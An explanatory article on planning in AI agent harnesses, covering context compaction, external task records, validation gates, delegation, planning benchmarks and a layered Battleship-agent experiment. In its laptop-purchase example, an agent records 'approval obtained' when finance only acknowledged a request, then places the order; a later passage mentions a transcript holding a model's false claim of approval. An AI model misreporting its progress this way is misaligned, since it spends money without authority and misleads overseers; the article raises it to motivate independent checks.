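# Planning in AI agent harnesses: task state, validation gates and delegation

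## What an agent harness is, and what it means to plan outside the model

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that runs it, which engineers call the harness. The agent works on a task in repeated steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's purchasing system. The model itself takes in text and produces text. The harness supplies the input text, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, keeps the records and ends the run.

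Any job of more than a few steps requires planning. Someone or something has to work out the steps and their order, track which are done, and change course when one fails. The model can write a plan when asked and read it again later. During 2025 and 2026, more people who build agents came to see planning as an ability of the whole system. Along with the model, that system includes the record of the task, the checks on each step, the memory, the division of work among several agents, and the operator, the person who assigns the work and can approve, correct or stop it.

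### How an agent runs

Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program from Princeton and Stanford, is a minimal example of the mechanism, at about 100 lines of Python. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares Mini-SWE-Agent's source code with that of ten other agents, most of them built for programming. The program starts a list with two messages, one holding general instructions and the other the task, and sends the list to the model. The model answers with a line of reasoning and a shell command. The program runs the command, adds the output to the list and sends the whole list again. This continues until the agent signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit on steps, cost or time. The model keeps nothing between calls, so it relies entirely on the list.

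The list cannot grow forever because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, reaches a million tokens (words or parts of words) in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Test logs, web pages and file listings use it up. The model's output can also get worse before the window is full. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of memory, skills and harness design, cites evidence that models retrieve information much less accurately from the middle of a long input.

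When the context window fills up, a harness can continue through compaction or a context reset. Compaction summarises the history in place, and seven of the eleven systems do this automatically at a set threshold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it begins when the text comes within 13,000 tokens of the usable limit. The harness removes images, has the model summarise the conversation, inserts a marker between the old history and the summary, and reloads up to five files. OpenCode, an open-source agent, gives the model its previous summary and asks it to keep the details that still hold and remove the stale ones, under fixed headings that include the objective, the state of the work and the next step. A context reset ends the session and starts a new one, in which the model sees only a written handoff. Hermes, from the company Nous Research, combines the two methods. Each compaction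 closes the session and opens a new one linked to it, and the old transcript stays searchable.

The next call lacks anything the summary or handoff leaves out, unless the harness fetches it from somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues list open files, temporary variables, hypotheses under test, partial plans and checkpoints as at risk. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe programming agents that, as a result, lose critical clues, repeat completed searches, and make late edits that contradict earlier ones.

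### What a harness contains

The phrase "harness engineering" dates from February 2026. Barbaste and colleagues trace it to a passing use by the software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto and a fuller definition by Trivedy at LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) credits Hashimoto and OpenAI. Both accounts agree that an agent is a model plus a harness. "Scaffold" is an older near-synonym for "harness".

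Barbaste and colleagues divide the harness into seven subsystems. The range between the smallest and the most elaborate version of each is very wide.

| Subsystem | What it does | Smallest version | Most elaborate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls and actions; handles stopping and failure | A plain loop over one shell tool (Mini-SWE-Agent) | A stored log of every event, with parallel actions (OpenHands) |
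| Model integration | Assembles the prompt and communicates with the model's provider | One call and one template (Mini-SWE-Agent) | Five separate transports and 29 provider profiles (Hermes) |
| Tools | Define and execute what the agent can do | Shell only (Mini-SWE-Agent) | 43 typed tools (Claude Code) |
| Memory and context | Rations the context window; keeps knowledge between sessions | An ever-growing message list (Mini-SWE-Agent) | A background agent that maintains long-term memory (Codex) |
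| Safety and permissions | Separates what may run from what needs approval or is forbidden | Limits on cost and steps (Mini-SWE-Agent) | Policy rules, a model that reviews risky commands, and an operating-system sandbox (Codex) |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates sub-agents | None (Aider) | Sub-agents that start their own sub-agents (Claude Code) |
| Extensibility | Lets users add capabilities | Interchangeable Python classes (Mini-SWE-Agent) | Plugins from a marketplace (Codex) |

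Planning has no row of its own, and it appears in several parts of these products. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe all have a planning mode, in which the agent can read the project but cannot change it. The one exception is in Mistral Vibe, where the agent can edit a plan file but must submit the plan for review before it can edit anything else. These harnesses also affect the plan through the loop, which determines when work stops, and through orchestration, which determines how tasks are assigned.

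A larger harness does not necessarily plan better. In spring 2026, Mini-SWE-Agent had a reported score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, while Codex, which has since grown to about 1.1 million lines of code, had 69.1%. The two used different models, so the scores cannot be used to rank the harnesses, but they do show that a capable model can finish many programming tasks with a very small harness. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that most of the extra code in commercial products serves safety, the user interface and extensions. Anyone who argues that planning belongs to the system therefore has to show which parts contribute to planning.

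### Two ways to plan the same purchase

Suppose a company asks an agent to buy 40 laptops. The job has four steps, each of which depends on the one before: collect quotes from three suppliers, choose one, get the finance department's approval for the amount, and place the order.

A monolithic planner handles all of this in a single component, usually one model call or one continuous session. The model writes the four steps as text, works through them and rereads the text to see where it is. This is often enough for four steps. But suppose the finance system replies "request received", and the model writes "approval obtained". Later, the harness compacts the history into a summary that keeps the model's sentence but drops the finance system's reply. In the next call, the model sees a plan with three steps finished, and the agent places the order. Rereading the plan cannot reveal the mistake,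 because the context contains no other record of step three.

Externalised planning holds the parts of the plan outside the model's context and runs them there. At the same moment in the purchase, the system's task state (its record of what the job requires and how far each step has got) might look like this:

| Step | Depends on | Status | Receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect three quotes | – | Done | Three dated quotes on file |
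| 2. Choose a supplier | 1 | Done | Supplier and total of €48,000 entered in the purchasing system |
| 3. Obtain approval | 2 | Pending | None; the request has a number but no decision |
| 4. Place the order | 3 | Blocked | None |

A receipt is evidence from the environment that a step ran, as opposed to the agent's statement that it did. Ordinary code can read this table and pick the next step, because a step is eligible only when its predecessors are done. A validation gate is a check that must pass before an action goes ahead or a step counts as done. Here, the gate runs before the ordering tool and looks up the approval in the finance system, so the model can't pass it by writing "approval obtained". Revising the plan is also a separate operation. If the supplier raises the price to €52,000 after finance has approved €48,000, a rule returns steps two and three to pending and logs the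 reason. The model still does the tasks it is good at, which here are reading the quotes, weighing them and writing the request to finance.

Zhou and colleagues explain the appeal of this arrangement with an idea from the psychologist Donald Norman. A shopping list replaces recalling what to buy with the easier task of recognising items on a page, rather than enlarging the shopper's memory. A task record does the same for an agent that would otherwise have to reconstruct its position from a long transcript.

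Planning outside the model depends on gates that the harness enforces in code. According to the description OpenCode gives the model for its editing tool, an edit will fail if the model has not read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues looked for code that enforces this and found none. Hermes does have code that enforces a related rule. If the model changes program files and then tries to finish without fresh evidence that the changes work, the harness starts another round of work instead of accepting the final answer.

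The 2026 reviews suggest that practice has moved part of the way towards the second picture. Zhou and colleagues write that current agents typically plan inside the context and lose the plan when the context resets. They see the field developing towards plans as "first-class harness objects", which are durable and can be inspected and revised. An early example is the stored task queue of BabyAGI, an experimental agent from 2023. They also expect some burdens to move back into the model as models improve. Fu and colleagues treat planning as a form of "harness control" and report that developers already keep plan files on long programming jobs. These files survive a context reset and record milestones, acceptance criteria, validation commands and recovery rules. People can review them and track changes to them with Git, the standard version-control tool.

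A plan file of this kind falls between the two pictures. It is outside the context window, but if only the model reads it and ticks off the steps, the model can wrongly mark a step as done there as easily as in a summary. Keeping a bad plan in a file also doesn't improve it. Fu and colleagues note that such files usually commit the agent to one way of dividing up the task and offer little help when that division is wrong.

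### What the argument predicts

The case for planning outside the model becomes useful when it is broken into claims that an experiment could refute. The general version is hard to dispute and not very informative.

An explicit task record should reduce lost and repeated work. An experimenter can test this by giving the same model the same tasks with and without the record and counting the steps it skips or repeats. Fu and colleagues cite two program-repair agents, SWE-agent and RepairAgent, as evidence that one model's results vary substantially with how the harness organises state and feedback. This supports the claim about task records only loosely, because state and feedback changed together. But a durable record preserves errors as well as facts, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a corrupted entry can silently distort later reasoning.

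Independent checks should stop errors from spreading to later steps. Their independence from the model matters most. A finance system's database is independent of the model, while a second call to the same model with the same misleading summary is much less so. The claim fails if the checks miss the errors that matter, or if they block so much good work that the agent does worse than it would without them.

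In bounded delegation, one agent gives part of the work to another and specifies the goal, context, tools and authority that go with it, as well as the form of the report back. This should keep each agent's context small. Hermes sets tight limits: a sub-agent starts with a fresh conversation, cannot have a tool that its parent lacks, cannot by default delegate further, and returns only a summary. This keeps the sub-agent's search results and dead ends out of the parent's context, but the parent also loses any detail that the summary omits. Delegation also costs money. Barbaste and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its multi-agent research system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation, but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

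External records should let a person who was not there establish what the agent did and on whose authority. Pi, a deliberately small open-source agent, writes each session to an append-only file, which provides a complete record of the conversation. Hermes, a far larger system, has no append-only audit log. Even a complete transcript may not be enough, since it can include a model's false statement that it obtained approval, so an auditor also needs separate records of the approvals.

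All four claims are hard to measure in isolation. Fu and colleagues caution that the reported benefits of planning depend heavily on the tools, the quality of the feedback and the number of attempts allowed in an experiment, and on whether the tasks contain long chains of dependent steps. Each extra layer of machinery also takes time and uses space in the context window. Zhou and colleagues argue that, past some point, more of the model's work goes into coordinating the modules than into the task.

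### The arithmetic of long tasks

Much of the interest in checks comes from the way small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it succeeds at all 50 steps of a task is 0.99^50, or about 60%. For 200 steps, it is about 13%.

Now add a gate after each step that catches and repairs 80% of errors. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the probability of a clean run of 50 steps rises to 0.998^50, about 90%. At 200 steps it is 67%. In general, with an error rate *e*, a gate that repairs a share *c* of errors, and *n* steps,

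P(all steps succeed) = (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*.

In the formula, a gate that repairs four out of five errors is worth as much as a model that makes one fifth as many errors. This is a strong argument for building gates, but it also shows how a better model could make a gate unnecessary.

Three assumptions hold the calculation up, and the experiments and deployed systems in later sections put pressure on all of them.

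The most familiar assumption is that errors are independent. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and errors cluster. If half of all tasks have steps that never fail and the other half have steps that fail 2% of the time, the average is still 99% per step, but the share of 50-step tasks without an error is 68% instead of 60%. The simple calculation therefore underestimates how many tasks finish without an error. It also overestimates how many errors the gate catches if the model and the gate tend to fail on the same cases.

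The calculation also assumes that the agent can repair any error a gate catches. A programmer can revert a faulty edit, but a company that has paid the wrong supplier may not get its money back. For irreversible steps, the gate has to come before the action, when less evidence is available.

Finally, the calculation leaves out correct steps that the gate rejects. If the gate permanently rejects 1% of them, the probability of success per step is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.80, or 98.81%, and the probability of completing 50 steps drops to 55%, which is lower than with no gate. With these numbers, the gate does more harm than good once it rejects more than about 0.8% of correct steps. The loss is smaller if the agent can appeal or try again, but a designer who measures only the errors a gate catches will not notice it.

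A similar issue arises when an agent repeats whole tasks. A company that buys laptops every month wants an agent that succeeds every time, and it can't judge that from an average success rate. The measure pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of *k* repeated attempts. Two agents can each succeed in 80% of attempts and have different pass^4 scores. If one always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^4 is 80%. If the other has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt, its pass^4 is 0.8^4, or 41%. An operator can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but has to check every task the second one does.

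## How well language models plan without outside checks

Every layer outside the model uses time and tokens, so whether one is worth adding depends on how well the model plans without it. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, measure this with puzzles where a program can check every plan.

### What counts as a correct plan

A planning task, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) define it in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, has five parts:

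Π = ⟨*S*, *A*, γ, *s*₀, *G*⟩.

*S* is the set of states the world can be in, and *A* is the set of actions. The transition function γ(*s*, *a*) gives the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*. It gives no result if *a* is not applicable in *s*. The task starts in *s*₀, and *G* is the set of states that satisfy the goal.

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is executable if each action can be applied in the state that the earlier ones produce, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. A shortest plan is a valid plan with the fewest possible actions. A task with no valid plan is unsolvable.

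Blocksworld is a standard planning test in which a single arm moves blocks. The arm can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. With two blocks, there are five possible states: A on B, B on A, both on the table, the arm holding A, and the arm holding B. For example, a task might start with A on B and require B on A.

| Sequence of actions | Verdict |
|---|---|
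| Pick up B | Not executable, because A is on top of B |
| Lift A off B; put A on the table | Executable but not valid, because B is not on A at the end |
| Lift A off B; put A back on B; lift A off B; put A on the table; pick up B; stack B on A | Valid, with six actions |
| Lift A off B; put A on the table; pick up B; stack B on A | Valid and shortest, with four actions |

If the goal were to have A on B and B on A at once, the only right answer would be that no plan exists.

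Researchers write the rules of such a domain in a formal language called PDDL. A program called VAL then steps through a proposed plan and reports the first action whose conditions are not met. Few validation gates in practical work are as good as VAL, which is fast and independent of the model and checks every rule of the puzzle.

### The model proposes and a verifier tests

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models can neither plan by themselves nor check their own plans. Much of its evidence came from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. Of 50 human volunteers given one task each, 39 (78%) solved it. The researchers then replaced the action names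 with unrelated words, so that "pick up" became "attack". This doesn't affect a classical planner, which searches for a plan using only the formal rules. But GPT-4, given one worked example, went from solving 206 tasks to solving 26, which suggested that it was matching familiar text.

As a remedy, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a loop in which a language model generates plans and critics check them. The user states the problem, and the model helps fill in what is missing. The model then generates a complete candidate plan and translates it into the notation the critics use. Hard critics, such as VAL, check correctness. Soft critics assess style or preferences, and a second language model can serve as one. A critic that rejects the plan can return only the rejection, one error, a full list of errors or a suggested repair. A controller combines this feedback into a new prompt,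 and the model generates another plan. The loop releases a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

An expert approves the rules once per domain, and the user clarifies the goal once per problem. Nobody guides the model between rounds, because a person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be doing the planning. Any plan the loop outputs is valid by the verifier's rules, but the loop may never output a plan, because the model may never propose a valid one.

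Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues had tested the central part of the loop on tasks that GPT-4 had already failed, 50 in each of three domains, with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL. GPT-4 solved 41 of the Blocksworld tasks (82%), after an average of 3.68 rounds, and 35 of the tasks (70%) in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. It solved only five of the Blocksworld tasks with misleading names. The 82% is a share of earlier failures, so it is not comparable with GPT-4's 34% on the whole Blocksworld set. If those 50 tasks were typical failures, GPT-4 with VAL would have solved about 88% of the whole set. Some of the gain may have come from the extra tries, since the experiment did not test retries without error messages.

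Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse on graph-colouring problems when it reviewed its own answers than with no review, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and went on to produce wrong ones.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Within days, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it on the same 600 Blocksworld tasks in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). It solved 97.8% of them, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. On versions with misleading names, it solved 52.8%, while no earlier model had reached 5%.

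On 110 larger tasks that needed at least 20 actions, o1-preview solved 23.6%. Of 100 unsolvable tasks, it recognised 27 and wrote a full, impossible plan for 54. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 of the original tasks in a fraction of a second each.

The same group then put o1-preview inside the verifier loop, as Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*.

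| Task set | Solved alone | Solved with verifier | Cost alone | Cost with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more actions | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze) | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trips through ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

The verifier was still useful with a better planner, but it could only select from the plans the model proposed. In the same loop, the smaller o1-mini improved only from 1% to 10% on the long Blocksworld tasks.

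Since then the strongest models have caught up with classical planners on some formal tasks without any loop. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), later extended to 2026 models, used 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains. The models received the PDDL rules and no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 actions.

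Random names no longer ruin the result either. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks with every name scrambled. Its reasoning text shows it still recognised four of the eight domains, so having seen similar puzzles may have helped it there. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the original names.

These totals hide large differences between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23 in one domain, but 16 to 31 in another. It also left about a third of all tasks unsolved, and someone without VAL would have no certain way to tell its valid plans from the rest. Classical planners are still clearly better when a task requires a shortest plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt from there, which works but can waste moves. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues,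 2026) found that reasoning models outperformed the classical planner LAMA on complicated Blocksworld tasks, but LAMA does not guarantee a shortest plan.

Models have kept improving on a harder kind of test, in which they see a picture of a puzzle, make a move and see the result. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses five such puzzles, including rotating pipes until they connect and untangling ropes. GPT-5.5 solved 8.0% of 1,500 episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol 19.8% and GPT-6 Astra 49.8%. A model can fail as easily by misreading the picture as by planning badly, so the scores understate how well these models plan from a written description.

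### Structure without a verifier

Many techniques restructure a model's reasoning without adding an outside check. The October 2026 evaluation by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measures what such techniques contribute. Its 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable, come from five domains. Two of the domains, assigning web traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in beds, are new. The systems see only a plain English description of each task. A hidden PDDL model determines whether each action is applicable, whether the plan reaches the goal and whether any plan exists.

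The study used four models without reasoning training (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite) because these techniques were designed for such models. The results are therefore useful for judging the techniques but are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

In the offline half of the study, each system used one of six prompting strategies to return a whole plan or declare the task unsolvable. The best combination, GPT-4o told to think step by step, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks, up from 57.5% with a plain prompt. Tree of Thoughts, a strategy in which the model generates and scores several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as a plain prompt and lowered the success rate for three of the four models. With only 40 solvable tasks, a difference had to reach 25 percentage points to remain significant after the statistical correction. None did, though smaller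 gains may still be real.

In the online half, an agent acted step by step through tools. It could inspect the current state at any time, but one inapplicable action ended the attempt. In principle this was no harder than working offline, because an agent could read the task in four calls, work out a full plan, and carry it out within the call budget. But every model did worse, and the best result was 40%. One inapplicable action also invalidates an offline plan, so the strict rule alone does not explain the drop. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. The agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and inapplicable actions ended about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks.

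One of the three agent designs had a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action. The critic saw the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state itself, so it missed the same errors as the agent and prevented almost none of them. Inapplicable actions ended 66% of attempts with the critic and 67% without it. The critic also added delay, and the share of attempts that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15%.

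Systems recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%) and wrongly gave up on a solvable one once in 1,440. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They tested small open models on 1,040 questions about planning and found two separate abilities in the pattern of answers. With larger models and longer reasoning, models got better at judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change, but hardly improved at judging which states the agent could ever reach. Recognising an unsolvable task requires the second ability.

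Huang and colleagues also tested a form of externalised planning by running the models inside OpenCode and having them keep four files, which listed the states still to explore, the states already visited, the dead ends and the candidate answers. Eight models could use this set-up, and seven of them had no better overall accuracy than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The models maintained the files themselves, and no outside check corrected wrong entries.

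A harness that uses formal rules can help much more, but the benefit depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports results for one such system, from 2025, on four sets of planning tasks. The system raised GPT-5-mini's average score from 76.6% to 91.6%. GPT-5.4 also improved greatly and solved every task in three of the sets. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% with or without the system.

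### What a puzzle can settle

VAL can show that a plan is valid only under the rules someone has written down. For the purchase of 40 laptops, a programmer could state in PDDL that an order requires approval, and VAL would reject any plan that places the order before getting approval. But it would accept a plan built on expired quotes if nobody had written a rule about expiry. It cannot check whether the staff need laptops of that kind, and the goal may change halfway through. Software test suites usually cover only part of what the customer wants. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that in work such as planning a space mission, each critic can at best report no objection from its own point of view.

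Puzzle results can also understate what an agent can do. Corrêa and colleagues allowed no tools, whereas a working agent could write a search program or call Fast Downward. Most of these puzzles also show the whole starting state and fit inside one context window, so they are weak tests of an agent that must discover facts as it goes or continue after a compaction. In Battleship, the subject of the next section, the ships are hidden, and the experiment there includes reasoning models playing without a harness.

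Tests closer to real work are somewhat less precise. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes unsolvable cases but has no transition model to check each action against. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) covers command-line jobs that took an average of 89 minutes per run, with automatic checks on intermediate results. The best of 17 models, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3%, and the average was 6.4%. Agents often ran out of time after partial progress, and many of those that stopped early had wrongly judged the work complete. All 17 models ran in the same harness, so the scores do not show how much a different harness would have helped. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists separating the model's contribution to long-task ability from the harness's among the field's most consequential open measurement problems.

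The results on formal tasks nevertheless weaken one argument for harnesses, which is that a model needs a program to break up its task or prescribe the order of steps. For a strong model on a clearly stated problem, that help may add nothing, as it did for Gemini 3 Flash.

Checking facts in the environment is useful even when the model plans well. A perfect plan for the laptops does not show whether finance has approved the money, and some harnesses use a separate auditor to check such facts in the real environment. A check is worth having before an irreversible payment even if the model is nearly always right. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a gate of this sort, a validator that blocks inapplicable actions before they run, but they did not build one and leave open whether an agent would recover after being stopped.

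## Which layer of a planning agent does the work: an experiment with Battleship

Many agents plan using a single prompt with instructions to track the situation, choose an action and reconsider if things go badly. If such an agent succeeds, we can't tell from its score which of these it did well. Deleting the instruction to reconsider is a weak test of whether reconsidering helps, because the model may reconsider anyway, and any change to the prompt can alter the rest of its reply.

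Similarly, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) objects that leaderboards comparing whole agents credit the model with a score that the harness helped to produce. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates the contributions of the model and the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and finds that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. But that method treats each harness as a single unit. Jeong and Son (2026), in *How Much LLM Does a Self-Revising Agent Actually Need?*, instead studied the parts of one harness by building a Battleship player in four layers and measuring the effect of adding each one.

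### The game

The experiment uses Collaborative Battleship, a game that Grand, Pepe and colleagues developed to study how people and models look for information (*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, 2025). Ships cover 14 cells of a hidden 8×8 board. A player called the Captain has 40 shots to hit all 14, and can also ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the board. A shot reveals one cell, while a question can cover a whole row or corner, but the answer is wrong 10% of the time. Questions don't use up shots, so the difficulty is in choosing useful ones and when to ask them.

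Besides wins, both studies report F1, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship cells found. For *h* hits in *n* shots,

F1 = 2*h* / (*n* + 14).

A Captain who hits the last ship cell with the 40th shot gets an F1 score of 0.519, while one who runs out of shots with a single ship cell left gets 0.481. Because F1 differs so little between a narrow win and a narrow loss, an agent can win many more games with almost the same average F1.

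### The four layers

The bottom layer tracks beliefs. It keeps 500 complete arrangements of the ships, called particles, that fit what the agent has seen, and fires at the cell that contains a ship in the most of them. It asks no questions. In agents that do ask, a noisy answer shifts the weight of each arrangement instead of eliminating any. Grand and colleagues give the rule for a board *s*:

new weight ∝ old weight × 0.9 if *s* agrees with the answer, or × 0.1 if it does not.

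Suppose 48% of the weight is on boards with a ship in the top row. After a "yes" to the question of whether that row has a ship, their share rises to 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.052), or 89%.

The planning layer adds a one-step preview, which applies the game's transition function to a possible action without performing it. The agent scores shots and questions this way, within fixed budgets for questions at different stages of the game. Grand and colleagues use an explicit rule for the same choice, which is to ask a question if

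0.95 × (expected chance of a hit after the answer) > (best chance of a hit now).

If the best shot now has a 30% chance of hitting, and a question would raise that to 42% on average, the left side is about 40%, so the agent asks the question.

Rule-based reflection comes next. The agent records what it expects from each action, compares that with the result, and computes

confidence = 1 − (prediction error + calibration error) / 2.

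Both errors are moving averages that give more weight to recent turns. When confidence stays low, the agent can change its own strategy settings. It has three preset changes, including one that concentrates the search on a region and one that favours finishing off a cluster of hits.

A gate controls these changes. By default, it opens only if four conditions hold:

- confidence is below 0.72;
- it has been low for at least two turns in a row;
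- no cooldown is running from an earlier change (a change starts one of three turns);
- a preview of the new settings predicts an improvement of at least 0.01.

The top layer uses the same gate, but a language model can write the revision in place of the presets. The model has nine billion parameters, which is small enough to run locally. No other layer calls a model during play. A person wrote the game's rules, the confidence calculation and the gate in a restricted programming language, so every value that led to a decision can be inspected.

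### One turn

Suppose 310 of the 500 arrangements have a ship at D5. The agent previews a shot there along with several questions, and the shot scores best. The agent records a 62% chance of a hit, fires and misses. The belief layer then drops the arrangements with a ship at D5 and draws replacements.

Suppose the miss raises the average prediction error to 0.34 and the calibration error is 0.26. Confidence is then 1 − 0.60/2 = 0.70, just under the threshold. If confidence was also low on the previous turn and no cooldown is running, the agent previews a change that would concentrate its search on the lower left of the board. The predicted improvement is 0.03, so the gate opens, the agent changes its settings and the cooldown starts. A predicted improvement of 0.005 would have been too small to open the gate, however low the confidence.

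In a bundled agent, all of this might appear as a sentence of model output about trying another area. Here, an experimenter can switch off revision without changing the belief tracking or the rest of the strategy, or replace the preset with a model and count the model calls.

### What each layer added

Each agent played 54 games, three on each of 18 artificially generated boards.

| Agent | Wins | Win rate | Average F1 | Questions per game | Turns using a model |
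|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking only | 27 | 50.0% | 0.522 | 0 | 0% |
| With planning | 40 | 74.1% | 0.539 | 11.9 | 0% |
| With reflection, revision off | 31 | 57.4% | 0.552 | 8.0 | 0% |
| With reflection, revision on | 30 | 55.6% | 0.551 | 8.0 | 0% |
| With model-written revision | 29 | 53.7% | 0.557 | 8.9 | 4.3% |

Planning produced the only large gain, and it did so without a language model. Jeong and Son describe the 95% intervals for the first two win rates as non-overlapping, but they do overlap slightly, at 37.1–62.9% and 61.1–83.9%. The overlap matters less than it seems, because two such intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant. A direct test is more useful. The agents won 67 of 108 games between them, or 62%. If both had that true win rate, the standard error of the difference would be

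√(0.62 × 0.38 × 2/54) = 0.093.

The observed difference of 24.1 percentage points is 2.6 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 42 percentage points. This test treats all 108 games as independent, but the agents played the same boards several times, so a comparison paired by board would be better.

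It is less clear that planning itself improved the results. The belief-only agent asked no questions and the planning agent asked about 12 per game, so the comparison does not separate the effect of having more information from the effect of using it well. Jeong and Son reply, correctly, that the preview determines which questions the agent asks and when, but this does not show how an agent with the same beliefs would do if it asked 12 questions at random.

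The earlier experiment by Grand and colleagues helps here because they added similar parts in smaller steps. The table below shows average F1 scores. In every row, a program uses tracked beliefs to choose the shots.

| Captain | Questions from Llama 4 Scout | Questions from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.614 | 0.614 |
| The model asks its own questions | 0.685 | 0.727 |
| A program picks the most informative of the model's suggestions | 0.741 | 0.753 |
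| A one-step preview also decides when to ask | 0.764 | 0.782 |

Asking questions at all, even a weak model's questions, accounts for about half of the total gain with Llama 4 Scout and two thirds with GPT-4o. Better selection and timing of questions account for the rest. If the split is similar in Jeong and Son's game, a good part of the 24 points comes from asking questions rather than planning what to ask.

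Jeong and Son's belief-only Captain may also have been a weak baseline. It lost half its games, while the belief-only Captain in the earlier study found 98.9% of ship cells and needed 29 shots on average. The boards differ, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but a weak bottom layer leaves more room for the next layer to improve play.

### Why the later layers won fewer games

All three agents with a reflection layer won less often than the planning agent. By the same test, the differences have p-values of about 0.07 with revision off, 0.04 with revision on and 0.03 with model-written revision. So the evidence that something above the planning layer hurt performance is only a little weaker than the evidence that planning helped.

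Revision cannot be the main cause, since most of the drop occurs even with revision switched off. Jeong and Son point to another change they made when they added reflection. The reflective agents follow a different policy for asking questions, and they ask about eight per game instead of 12. This fits the suspicion that asking questions helps win games. The experiment therefore does not measure the effect of adding reflection to the planning agent, which would require the same question policy in both.

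The fair test of rule-based reflection is to compare results with revision on and off, and these differ by one game. Jeong and Son argue that large positive and negative effects offset each other in this average. Revision raised F1 by 0.140 on one board, where wins rose from one of three games to all three, and lowered it by 0.148 on another. They conclude that the mechanism works but needs better calibration, because it helps when the agent is confused for several turns but does harm when a brief dip in confidence would have passed by itself.

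The evidence for this is thin. Each board has only three games, and any change to an agent's strategy will make some boards go better and others worse by luck. The chart shows two distinct groups of boards, but its 12 boards come from lists of the largest gains and losses, which tend to leave out boards where little changed.

Jeong and Son's main case study is a single game on a board labelled B17. With revision on, the agent changed its settings on turns 2, 12 and 15 and won with an F1 of 0.609, which corresponds to 32 shots. With revision off, it used all 40 shots and scored 0.333, or nine hits. Dividing the gain of 0.276 by the three games played on B17 gives 0.092, the average gain reported for the board, so the other two games added no net gain. The log shows when the agent changed its settings and which rule it applied, which a bundled prompt would not have recorded. Jeong and Son would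 need many more games to establish that the changes caused the win.

### The model as a residual

Jeong and Son call the language model's part in this agent a residual, meaning the work left after explicit code handles the rest. The agent called the model on 101 turns across the 54 games. Compared with no revision, F1 rose by 0.005 and wins fell from 31 to 29. In an earlier run of 18 games, the win rate rose from 50.0% to 61.1%. These differences are too small to show whether the model helped.

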